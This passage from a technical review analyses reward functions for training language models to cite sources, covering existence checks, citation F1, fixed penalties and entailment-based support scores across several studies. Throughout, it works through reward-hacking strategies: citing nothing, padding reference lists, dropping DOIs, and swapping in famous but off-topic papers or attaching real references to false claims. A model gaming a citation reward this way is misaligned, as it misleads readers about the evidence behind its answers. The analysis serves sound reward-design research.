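R = (V − 2I) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

and R = −1 if N is zero. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The last row of the table comes from a run that continued from step 750 with a constant learning rate.

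| Checkpoint | References per answer | References that failed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.2 | 85.5% | −1.56 |
| Step 250 | 7.6 | 81.6% | −1.46 |
| Step 500 | 7.3 | 81.0% | −1.46 |
| Step 750 | 7.7 | 76.7% | −1.31 |
| Step 1,000 | 7.6 | 79.2% | −1.36 |
| Step 1,479 | 7.7 | 79.7% | −1.41 |

By step 750, the number of verified references across the 160 answers had risen from 168 to 287. The average reward improved on 30 of the 40 questions, which would happen by chance about twice in a thousand if training had no effect. The size of the gain is less certain, because Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions and ran the training with one seed. More than three-quarters of the references still failed. An untrained 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did better, at 68.5%.

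Some of the gain may come from the model leaving out DOIs. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, which Goyal interprets as more careful citing, since the model had often invented DOIs. A reference to a real paper seems to fail the check if its DOI is wrong, but it can pass on its title if it has no DOI. In the one example Goyal prints in full, four of the untrained model's six failures were mismatched DOIs. Removing the DOIs from the untrained model's references and scoring them again would show how much of the improvement came from recalling more real papers.

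#### The incentive to cite nothing

The penalty of −1 for an answer with no references was supposed to stop the model from avoiding citations. Whether it does so depends on p, the share of references that pass. The main term of the reward is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

which exceeds −1 only if p is above 1/3. The deduction for uncited sentences can raise that threshold to 0.37. Below it, a policy earns more by citing nothing.

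The model's p stayed below the threshold throughout training. It was 0.145 at the start and 0.233 at step 750, for which the formula gives rewards of −1.57 and −1.30, very close to the measured values. A model that never cited anything would have scored −1, higher than the best checkpoint's reward. In a group with two answers whose references are all fabricated, one with a quarter of its references valid and one with no references, the rewards are −2, −2, −1.25 and −1, so the answer with no references gets the largest advantage, +1.26.

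The policy did not learn to leave out references, and references per answer rose slightly. This is probably because it almost never wrote an answer without references, so GRPO had almost none to reinforce. A different prompt or a longer run could produce such answers.

The floor should therefore depend on when the designer wants the model to cite nothing. With a floor of f, citing nothing scores higher whenever p is below (f + 2)/3, so a floor of 0 puts the threshold at 2/3. A floor of −2 removes the incentive to cite nothing, but a model that knows no suitable paper then loses no reward by inventing one.

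The reward also favours short reference lists. Because the main term is an average, dropping the reference least likely to be real raises the expected score. This effect appears in the untrained model's few answers with a positive reward, which averaged only 2.5 references.

#### The six-part audit

Goyal checked the step-750 model for signs of reward hacking in six ways:

- **Recycling across questions:** the five most reused references made up 1.6% of all citations, the same as before training.
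- **Duplicates within an answer:** the rate stayed near 10%.
- **Mismatched markers:** every inline marker matched an entry in the reference list.
- **Stuffing:** no sentence had four or more citations.
- **Length of the reference list in answers with a positive reward:** the average rose from 2.5 to 7.5, close to the overall average of 7.7.
- **Distribution of rewards:** the share of answers in which every reference failed fell from 39% to 28%, while the share with a positive reward rose only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

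The first four results rule out the trick that Hu and colleagues found. The other two, which Goyal considers more decisive, involve only about three and four of the 160 answers (1.9% and 2.5%), far too few to show that the model had stopped scoring well by citing sparsely. The fall in fully fabricated answers is better evidence because it involves about 17 answers. None of the six tests measures whether the references are relevant, or whether dropping DOIs made the tests easier to pass.

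### Do rewards cause models to invent sources?

Goyal's experiment shows that a reward for real references can reduce fabrication, but not that earlier rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi pre-registered a study of whether they did, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

The study has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions ask for well-known sources, 100 for real but rarely cited ones, and 100 for sources that do not exist. Twelve model checkpoints answered every question under four prompts. Three were base models, and the other nine came from later stages of training the same models. The main measure is the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

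| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers don't explain the rise in the post-trained models, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources led to 28.4 points less fabrication than the citation prompt. The base models' figure is low because they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so it isn't evidence of careful citation. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points, and the new base model fabricated more when asked for citations.

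Part of the effect arises because the post-trained models cited more when asked, and an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a fake. Adjusting for the number of citations made the difference much smaller but did not remove it.

#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi expected that if models invent sources because training rewarded them for it, fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about real but obscure sources, because a model is unlikely to remember such a source and so more likely to invent one. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but not significantly more steeply than on questions about well-known sources.

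With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate pointed slightly in the opposite direction. The second result is moderate evidence against the prediction.

The timing of the increase also weakens the case for reward hacking. The odds of a fabricated citation were already 10 times as high as in the base models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and uses no reward. They were 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. A reward could have contributed to the later increase, but it can't directly explain the earlier, larger one.

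Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible but unproven because the prediction failed and plain instruction-following is a rival explanation. Training copies of one model with different rewards could distinguish between the two explanations.

#### A judge that changed during the study

The study also shows how difficult open-set checking is. Naboulsi's first verifier searched five databases and sorted citations into real, fabricated and unverifiable. It agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample of 50. Adding an LLM judge with web search raised agreement to 96%, but always answering "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels.

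The databases also confirmed some fake citations. Of 20 citations they had confirmed in the harder sample, only 12 were real according to the human labels. Naboulsi then had the judge re-examine 6,852 citations at risk of this error. The two studies also define a fake citation differently. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or journal as a minor error, but a real title with another paper's authors as a fabrication. Goyal's formula could accept such a fabrication.

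The judge's standards shifted partway through the work, although the mix of citations barely changed. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the last 7,980. In the middle period, it reached 12.9% of its verdicts without looking anything up, compared with 1.6% earlier. That share later fell to 1.1%, but the fabrication rate stayed high, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

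The shift did not detectably favour any stage of training, and there was mixed evidence that it affected some prompts more than others. In a training run, the same shift would make the policy appear to suddenly invent more sources. GRPO compares rollouts that the judge scores at about the same time, which limits the distortion of the advantages, but the reward curve would still be misleading. Scoring a fixed set of citations at regular intervals would reveal the shift.

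### Real sources that do not fit the claim

An existence check gives a real source full credit even if it is irrelevant or contradicts the claim. In Goyal's experiment, the trained model shifted towards citing famous papers, and mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This sometimes helped. On a question about irritable bowel syndrome, the model began with a real review from that journal, and five of its nine references passed, compared with two of eight before training.

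Asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that effect, while the trained model cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward encourages this substitution because a model is more likely to recall a famous paper correctly and isn't penalized if the paper is off-topic. Goyal also acknowledges that a model could attach real references to false statements and still pass.

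Even a judge with web access can miss cases where a real work is cited for a claim it does not support. Naboulsi planned to count such citations, but the judge never used that category in 31,980 verdicts. They were probably present, since they were common among the search agents that Jeong tested.

A designer can confirm that an existence check misses misplaced citations by shuffling the citation markers among an answer's sentences. Almost every claim then has the wrong source, but the existence score does not change because the cited sources are the same.

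## Scoring citations against labelled sources

If a dataset labels the gold sources for each question, citation F1 can tell the right source from other real ones. With C as the set of cited sources and S as the gold set, its formula simplifies to

F1 = 2|C ∩ S| / (|C| + |S|)

The citation-F1 formula doesn't specify how to treat repeated citations or empty sets, what counts as one source, or how to average, and each of these choices changes what the policy learns.

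### Choices that change the score

Suppose [2] is the only gold source, and an answer cites [2] three times and [5] once. If the program counts each cited source once, precision is 1/2 and F1 is 0.667. If it counts every marker, precision is 3/4 and F1 is 0.857, so repeating a correct citation raises the score. If it treats each repeat as an error, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4. Counting every marker encourages the repetition that Hu and colleagues saw with Chinese statutes, but penalising repeats unfairly lowers the score of a long answer that needs the same source for several claims.

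An answer with no citations scores 0 if the question has gold sources. If the question has no gold sources, the formula gives 0/0 for that answer, and the designer has to choose a value. A value of 1 rewards the model for citing nothing when no supplied source is relevant. With a value of 0, every answer to that question gets the same citation score, so the score provides no training signal.

Citation F1 can depend heavily on which parts of a citation must match. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow each sentence of its answer with the source sentences that support it, and to label each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. The model's F1 was 51.21 when the document, sentence and label all had to match, and 92.43 when only the document number had to match.

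A program can compute F1 once for the whole answer or separately for each claim. Suppose one claim should cite [1], another should cite [2], and the answer swaps the two markers. F1 is 1 for the whole answer but 0 for each claim. Like an existence check, whole-answer F1 doesn't test whether each source is attached to the right claim. Scoring by claim does, but it requires labels for every claim and a rule for matching the model's sentences to the labelled claims.

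The order of averaging can change an F1 score. *GenProve* reports an average document precision of 94.45 and an average recall of 93.16, which have a harmonic mean of 93.80. Its reported F1 of 92.43 is lower than both averages, which can happen when a program computes F1 for each item and then averages the results. For the six rival systems in the same comparison, the reported F1 matches the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The comparison therefore seems to mix two conventions, which lowers *GenProve*'s score by about 1.4 points.

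### Why F1 pays for extra citations

Suppose the prompt supplies n sources, exactly one is gold, and the policy cannot tell which. It cites k of them at random. The gold source is among them with probability k/n. If so, precision is 1/k, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/(k + 1). Otherwise F1 is 0. The expected score is

E[F1] = (k/n) × 2/(k + 1) = 2k / (n(k + 1))

This rises with k, so a policy that knows nothing does best by citing everything.

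A common remedy is to give precision more weight with the F-beta score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1 is the case β = 1. A smaller β favours precision, and β = 0 gives precision alone. In the same example, the expected score is

E[F_β] = k(1 + β²) / (n(k + β²))

which still rises with k for every β above 0. The table gives the expected scores for n = 5. Its last two columns show scores that do not reward extra citations here. Intersection over union is the number of sources in both C and S divided by the number in either. The fixed charge pays 5 × recall and deducts 2 for each wrong citation.

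| Sources cited | F1 | F-beta, β = 0.5 | Intersection over union | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.222 | 0.200 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.231 | 0.200 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 0.320 | 0.235 | 0.200 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.238 | 0.200 | −3.0 |

With β = 0.5, citing every source scores 19% higher on average than citing one at random, compared with 67% higher under F1. Intersection over union gives both strategies the same expected score only because there is a single gold source. With two gold sources among five, its expected value rises from 0.20 for one random citation to 0.40 for all five.

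A real policy usually assigns some sources a higher probability of being correct than others. If there is one gold source, adding a citation raises expected F1 when the added source's probability of being gold exceeds half the current expected F1. Suppose the policy gives its best candidate a 50% chance and the next one 30%. Citing only the best gives an expected F1 of 0.5. Citing both raises it to 0.533, because 30% is more than half of 0.5. If the reward is Fβ with β = 0.5, the added source's probability must exceed 0.8 times the current expected score, which is 40% here, so citing only the best candidate gives the higher expected reward.

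The incentive to over-cite fades as the policy learns to tell sources apart. If it assigns 90% probability to one source, no other can reach the 45% needed to raise expected F1. Over-citing is therefore most likely early in training and on questions where the policy remains uncertain. The Thai legal reward uses plain F1, and LongRLVR, a method for training models on long documents, uses an F-beta score, so both give some incentive to over-cite.

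### A fixed charge for each wrong citation

A designer can instead pay a × recall and deduct c for every wrong citation. A source with probability p of being gold then adds a × p/|S| on average and costs c × (1 − p), so it is worth citing if

p > c / (c + a/|S|)

In the random example, the penalty must exceed a/(n − 1) for guessing to lose reward on average. With a = 5, that threshold is 1.25 for five sources and 2.5 for three. A penalty of 2 would therefore discourage a policy from citing at random when there are five sources, but when there are three, the policy would still gain reward by citing them all.

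*RAG-RL* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with a = 5 and c = 2, and added 5 points for an exactly correct answer and a smaller reward for format. Citing a source then raises the expected reward if the source's probability of being gold is above 29% when there is one gold source, 44% when there are two and 62% when there are four. The threshold rises because the reward divides the 5 points for recall among the gold sources, while the penalty for each incorrect citation stays at 2. A fixed reward for each correct citation would keep the threshold constant.

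They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 5,000 questions from each of three datasets whose questions all need facts from at least two passages. They varied the number of distractors, which are passages that don't help answer the question. One model was trained only on the hardest prompts. Another, called min-max, was trained on prompts with at most one distractor for the first half of training and on the hardest prompts for the second half. At test time, the prompt contained all the gold passages and up to 18 distractors.

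| Citation F1 | Untrained | Hardest prompts only | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.47 | 73.93 | 81.64 |
| MuSiQue | 25.35 | 53.07 | 64.48 |
| 2Wiki | 40.18 | 77.08 | 76.37 |

With min-max training, the word-overlap F1 of answers on MuSiQue also rose, from 25.88 to 47.18. Huang and colleagues suggest that easy prompts teach the model how to cite before it has to choose among many passages. Over-citing can still earn a positive reward on easy prompts, where citing two gold passages and one distractor scores 3 of a possible 5 points. On a hard prompt with 18 distractors, citing every passage scores −31.

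With the format reward alone, min-max training raised citation F1 on MuSiQue from 25.35 to 42.21, about 43% of the gain from the full reward, so the citation reward does not account for the whole improvement. This comparison removed the answer and citation rewards together, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain came from the citation reward.

A fixed penalty can also make a policy too cautious. Citing nothing earns 0 under either scheme, but a doubtful citation has a negative expected value under a fixed penalty, whereas F1 never falls below 0. One test in *RAG-RL* may reflect such caution. It supplied only gold passages, so a model that cited everything would have scored 100. The min-max model scored 81.51 on MuSiQue and 93.13 on HotpotQA, so it probably left out some passages it should have cited. It was still far less prone to this than the untrained model, which scored 58.16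 and 63.26.

### Making the answer reward depend on recall

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models to check claims. The model searches a collection up to three times, labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists its evidence. The reward is

R = 2w × (1 if the label is correct, otherwise 0) + |C ∩ S| / |C ∪ S| + format

where the format part is 0 or 1. The weight w is 1 if the model lists all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it lists more than half and 0 otherwise. It is meant to stop the model from earning the label reward with a lucky guess. Claims that lack enough information always have w = 1, because their gold evidence is often partial.

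The weight w depends only on recall, so it strengthens the incentive to over-cite. Suppose a claim has two gold items, and the model has the right label and is certain of one item. Before the format reward, listing only that item earns 0.5, because citing exactly half of the gold items earns no label reward. Listing both gold items and two irrelevant ones earns 2.5. With intersection over union alone, adding a doubtful second item raises the expected reward if its chance of being gold is above 25%. With w, a chance above about 6% is enough.

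The results show little sign of the predicted padding. He and colleagues report how often an answer has the right label and all the gold evidence, and how often it has both with no extra evidence. The difference is the share of answers whose only fault is extra evidence. This share fell on four of the five test sets for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and on three for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. On FEVER, a collection of short claims, it fell from 28.2 to 6.8 points for the Qwen model. Intersection over union may have been enough to discourage padding, since every extra item lowers it and three searches return only a limited number of candidates.

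Training also improved the choice of evidence. Qwen's average intersection over union rose from 0.233 to 0.463 on FEVER and from 0.194 to 0.271 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. But more than half of the gain in fully correct answers on SciFact came from claims that lack enough information, for which the evaluation relaxes the evidence requirement.

He and colleagues also removed each part in turn. Without the evidence reward, evidence quality improved for about 40 steps and then declined. Without w, the share of Qwen's answers that covered all the gold evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps and only partly recovered. They interpret this as the model finding a shortcut to the right label. These results are good evidence that a label reward can gradually lower citation quality unless another part of the reward prevents it.

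### Scoring each sentence and its relation to the source

The reward in *GenProve* works at a finer level. Each citation is a triple of document, sentence and relation. For each sentence in the reference answer, the program finds the most similar generated sentence and computes F1 between their sets of triples. The citation reward is the average over the M reference sentences:

R_prov = (1/M) × Σ g_k × F1_k

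where g_k is 1 if the two sentences are similar enough (a cosine similarity of at least 0.50) and 0 otherwise. A separate reward, R_sim, measures how closely each generated sentence matches the wording of its nearest reference sentence, averaged over the generated sentences. The total is a weighted sum of the two.

Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 12,540 annotated answers, then ran GRPO on 5,256 more. In the table, BLEU measures word overlap with the reference answer, and an LLM judge scores both the text and the citations.

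| Training | Citation F1 | BLEU | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.48 | 41.82 | 2.62 |
| Plus GRPO, both rewards | 51.21 | 42.22 | 3.14 |
| Plus GRPO, citation reward only | 60.32 | 24.60 | 2.71 |
| Plus GRPO, similarity reward only | 24.67 | 11.94 | 2.20 |

Imitation raised citation F1 from 32.53 to 50.48, and GRPO with both rewards added only 0.73. GRPO improved the judge's scores more. With the citation reward alone, F1 rose by almost 10 points, so selecting by citation F1 alone would favor this model, but its answers moved far from the reference text. R_prov doesn't count generated sentences that match no reference sentence, and wording affects it only through the similarity threshold.

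Training on the similarity reward alone halved citation F1 and also lowered BLEU, which is odd for a reward based on wording. The way the rewards are averaged may explain this. R_sim averages over the sentences the model writes, so one safe sentence can score highly, whereas R_prov averages over the reference sentences and gives 0 for each missing one. A model trained only on R_sim may therefore have learned to write very short answers, which would lower both citation F1 and BLEU. Comparing answer lengths would test this.

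The reward requires an exact match on the relation, so a triple that cites the right sentence but labels an inference as a compression gets no credit, just like a citation to an irrelevant sentence. Such mistakes are common because the relations differ greatly in difficulty. The judge gave the fully trained model 4.43 out of 5 for quotations, 2.45 for compressions and 1.40 for inferences. Partial credit for the right sentence with the wrong label would distinguish the two kinds of error.

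### Recall alone, and limits on the number of citations

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by calling chemistry tools, such as a program that looks up a compound's molecular weight. Each question comes with a gold list of calls, much as a citation dataset comes with gold sources. They compared three rewards that used F1 with one that used recall and had no precision term.

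With the recall reward, the policy found 98.25% of the required tools by making 18.33 calls per question, although the average question needed only 3.15. Half the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and precision was 19.70%. In 97% of cases, the policy reached its call limit without giving an answer. With the F1 rewards, it made 3.06 to 3.16 calls per question and always finished.

One F1 reward compared sets of tool names, so it did not penalize repeated calls, while the other counted each repeat as an error. Repeats made up 0.6% and 1.1% of calls, so F1 on sets was enough to keep them rare here.

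The tool-choice experiment is strong evidence against rewarding recall alone, but only weak evidence that F1 prevents over-citing. The untrained model already chose tools with a precision of 85%, so it was rarely unsure which ones to call. F1 rewards extra citations only when the model is unsure, which is more common when a prompt contains several similar passages.

Limiting citations directly requires no gold labels. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* combines its penalty above 3.5 citations per source with a limit on the number of sources. A policy could get around the ratio alone by adding sources, or the source limit alone by citing the same sources indefinitely. With five sources, the most that the reward typically allows, the policy can use up to 17 citations without this penalty. The reward also deducts 0.6 for duplicate entries in the reference list, and 1 if any reference is missing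 from the search logs.

Such a ratio would probably have caught the repeated statutes that Hu and colleagues found, but it does not measure whether a source is relevant. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, the score for consistent citations rose from −0.93 to 0.79 (maximum 1). The score applies the same rules as the reward, so the rise shows that the policy learned those rules but does not show that it chose better sources.

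### One recorded citation, and labels that miss valid sources

Some datasets record only one correct source. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes passages from computer science papers, removes a citation from each and trains Qwen3-4B to find the missing paper. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a public index of research, and has five actions in which to search, read and select one paper. The reward is 1 if it selects the originally cited paper and 0 otherwise.

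The model can select only one paper here, so it cannot over-cite. After GRPO training on 350 passages, accuracy on 299 newer passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. The 95% interval for the gain is 6.4 to 14.5 points, which accounts for the choice of test passages but not for variation between training runs. On biomedical passages, which the training data did not include, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.

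Accuracy is the share of passages whose search results include the right paper, multiplied by the share of those for which the model selects it. The first share rose from 58.6% to 68.1% and the second from 84.2% to 87.7%, so most of the gain came from better searching. In one case, the untrained model drifted into searches about cognitive psychology, while the trained model kept searching with the passage's terms and found the paper immediately.

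Choi and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in any search result, which rewards search recall regardless of what the model then selects. With 350 training passages, accuracy was 52.0% with the bonus and 59.8% without it, and the right paper appeared in the results less often with the bonus. With 1,000 passages, the two rewards performed about equally well. Choi and colleagues tested only one size of bonus.

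This reward is flawed because another paper may fit a passage as well as the labelled one does. Choi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the test passages and found a plausible alternative source for 15. The labelled paper directly supported the passage in only 68 cases, gave background in 20, and was merely related in six. A model can therefore earn the reward by citing a paper that doesn't support the claim, or earn nothing for citing one that does.

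GRPO penalizes the selection of valid papers that are missing from the labels. If one rollout selects the labelled paper and another selects an equally good unlabelled one, the second gets a negative advantage. Over many questions, the policy learns which of several valid papers authors tend to cite, which is more useful for reconstructing citations than for supporting claims.

Incomplete labels also strengthen the incentive to over-cite. Suppose two sources are equally valid, but the dataset labels only one of them and the policy cannot predict which. Citing one source has an expected F1 of 0.5, while citing both has an F1 of 0.667, as in the earlier derivation with n = 2. The extra citation does the reader no harm here, but the score would be the same if the second source were irrelevant.

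One way to deal with faulty labels is to remove doubtful examples. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o each claim with enough information to check it, and kept the claim only if GPT-4o reproduced the label and the evidence exactly. About 70% of the claims passed. This filtering probably removes many faulty labels, but it also removes claims that are hard for GPT-4o and favours the evidence GPT-4o would choose. Reviewing a sample by hand, as Choi and colleagues did, at least shows how often the reward penalises citing a valid source.

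### What the overlap leaves out

F1 scores each source as right or wrong on its own, but an answer often depends on several sources together. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. One document names the director and another gives the birthplace. Citing only the first gives an F1 of 0.667, although that document alone cannot answer the question. Citing both, plus a document about a different director, gives 0.8, even though the extra document could lead the model to the wrong answer.

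Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, designed a reward around such cases. Their model reads a long text and keeps a list of evidence. It can add an item, drop one, or link two that work together, before it answers. A separate model with fixed weights, called the verifier, measures how much the list helps to predict the correct answer:

V(E) = (ℓ(∅) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(∅)

Here ℓ(E) is the verifier's average loss per token on the correct answer given the evidence E, and ∅ is an empty list. A higher V means the evidence makes the correct answer more predictable.

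The reward for dropping an item is the resulting change in V, so removing a misleading document earns a positive reward. The reward for adding an item is 0.6 times the immediate change in V, plus 0.4 times the amount V would fall if the item were removed from the final list. The later credit is necessary because the first of two documents may be useless until the second is added. A link earns a reward if the two items are worth more together than separately.

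Gao and Marttinen compared this design with one that rewarded only correct answers and one that also rewarded F1 between the final list and the gold evidence. The table gives accuracy on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts.

| Model | Answer reward only | With evidence F1 | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

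Adding the F1 reward improved results by about one point, and *MAVEN* added another 3.4 to 4.2. On 150 questions with labelled evidence, Qwen2.5-14B trained with the F1 reward found much more of the gold evidence but kept a relatively high share of distractors. *MAVEN* found more than 85% of the gold evidence and kept far fewer distractors. The F1 result fits the derivation above, since keeping a document of uncertain relevance often raises the expected reward.

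Besides using a different score, *MAVEN* gives each action its own advantage, whereas an ordinary F1 reward gives one advantage to the whole rollout. When Gao and Marttinen computed the rewards from the final list alone, accuracy fell well below that of the full method. Part of the gain therefore comes from assigning credit more precisely, and a designer could not expect the full gain from only replacing F1 with V.

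V also needs only the correct answer, so it can reward a useful passage that nobody labelled. But it depends on the verifier, which may be able to answer without the passage or may respond to a passage that merely repeats the answer. To reduce the influence of prior knowledge, Gao and Marttinen compared the probability of the correct answer with those of similar wrong ones. This raised accuracy only from 43.5 to 44.1, so they kept the simpler version.

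## Scoring whether the cited text supports the claim

A support check gives the cited text and the claim to a second model, which estimates whether the text supports the claim. It doesn't need gold-source labels, which are expensive to produce and often miss other valid sources. A designer can therefore train on unlabelled questions, but the reward is only as accurate as the second model's judgments.

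The usual test is whether the cited passage entails the sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the sentence. A second model applies this test. It can be an LLM judge or an entailment checker, which is a small model trained only for this task.

### The ALCE definitions

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark whose definitions many later rewards adapt. ALCE splits an answer into sentences, each of which can cite up to three 100-word passages. TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters, checks whether the cited passages support the sentence.

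- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is useful. A citation is useful if its passage entails the sentence alone, or if the other cited passages fail to entail the sentence without it. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

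Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and has eight lanes [1][2][3]." Passage [1] gives the year, [2] gives the number of lanes and [3] describes the paint. Together they entail the sentence, so its citation recall is 1.

| Citation | Entails the sentence alone | Other two entail it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1], the year | No | No | 1 |
| [2], the lanes | No | No | 1 |
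| [3], the paint | No | Yes | 0 |

The sentence's citations have an average precision of 2/3. If all three passages gave both facts, all three citations would be precise. Gao and colleagues deliberately allow this redundancy because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

The rule handles partial support badly. Suppose [3] also gives the year but not the lanes. If either [1] or [3] is removed, the remaining citations still support the sentence, and neither passage entails it alone. Both citations therefore score 0 and average precision falls to 1/3, even though a reader needs one of them. Deleting either one raises precision to 1.

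Citation precision depends heavily on how the designer defines it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers with ALCE's metric and a revised one. Precision rose from 39.54 with ALCE's metric to 72.33 with the revised one, while recall rose from 23.69 to 26.11.

### Rewards placed on particular tokens

An early attempt to train on these definitions came in February 2024, when Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned each one into a reward at a particular point in the answer:

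- at the end of the answer, +0.2 for each expected fact that it contains and −0.2 for each one that it misses
- at the end of each sentence, +0.2 if the cited passages entail it and −0.2 if they don't
- at the closing bracket of each citation, +0.2 if the citation is precise and −0.2 if it isn't.

In the bridge sentence, the brackets of [1] and [2] each receive +0.2, the bracket of [3] receives −0.2 and the full stop receives +0.2. A single reward for the whole sentence would be +0.4 and wouldn't show that [3] was the problem. GRPO wouldn't single out [3] either, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Huang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which has an extra network that predicts the remaining reward at each token, so the algorithm can reinforce or discourage different parts of an answer separately.

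The starting model, LLaMA-2-7B, first learned to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers and was then trained on about 3,000 questions. The experiments tested both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. The sentence-by-sentence version keeps the eight best partial answers after each new sentence. The table gives citation scores on two sets of questions that need prose answers.

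| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.80 | 67.99 | 49.69 | 45.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward at the end | 75.77 | 70.12 | 51.77 | 49.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards on tokens | 76.30 | 72.38 | 51.29 | 51.09 |
| Rejection sampling, whole answers | 74.86 | 68.48 | 54.10 | 48.95 |
| Rejection sampling, sentence by sentence | 76.71 | 74.35 | 58.75 | 55.03 |
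| Sentence-by-sentence sampling, then token rewards | 77.83 | 76.33 | 60.86 | 60.23 |

Within reinforcement learning, assigning rewards to individual tokens raised precision by about two points and hardly changed recall. The larger gains came from sentence-by-sentence rejection sampling, which also changes how the model searches for a good answer, so the results are only modest evidence for token-level rewards. The same checker, TRUE, supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so some of the gain may be specific to it.

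To see what each reward contributed, Huang and colleagues repeated the sentence-by-sentence sampling with some rewards removed. These are the results for ASQA:

| Rewards used | Expected facts found | Citation recall | Citation precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.24 | 77.65 | 74.96 | 51.3 |
| Facts only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 67.54 | 56.3 |
| Citations only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 75.69 | 55.9 |

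Rewarding only the facts lowered citation recall by 28 points and raised correctness by one point. Dropping the reward for facts did little harm on ASQA. On QAMPARI, where each answer is a list, it lowered the share of expected facts that the answers included from 17.48% to 12.62% without improving the citations.

These rewards are summed across the answer, whereas ALCE's scores are averages. A sentence with one citation earns +0.4 if it passes both checks and −0.4 if it fails, so adding a sentence raises the expected total whenever its chance of passing exceeds 50%. A search limit of five sentences on ASQA and ELI5 probably restrained this incentive to write more. Summing such rewards without a limit should lead to longer answers.

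The best model made 19 citation errors in 30 answers, as calculated from the reported error percentages. The model misread its sources in 12 cases, cited an irrelevant passage in six and gave the wrong passage number in one. Huang and colleagues also noticed that answers had become more extractive (closer to the wording of the passages).

### A reward for whole reports

*DR Tulu* (November 2025) adapts the idea to long reports by a search agent. Its program computes the citation reward in six steps:

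1. Split the report into claims, each with its cited snippets, if any.
2. Ask an LLM judge how well the snippets, joined together, support the claim. The support score r is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Ask the judge whether the joined snippets are relevant to the claim. The relevance score p is 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.
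4. Compute the claim's F1 with r as recall and p as precision, or 0 if both are 0.
5. Average F1 over all the claims.
6. Compute the final reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that are valid

A report with no citations gets 0 for the second term. The following report has five claims, and all its identifiers are valid.

| Claim | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
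| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Cited, relevant snippet but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mean F1 is 0.533 and the reward is 0.72, although only one of the four claims that need a source has full support. Valid identifiers alone contribute 0.4 of the 0.72 reward.

The relevance score almost never changes the result. If the snippets give no support, F1 is 0 regardless of their relevance. If they support at least half of the claim, they are also relevant, unless the judge's two answers are inconsistent. A designer could drop the relevance question to save one judge call per cited claim.

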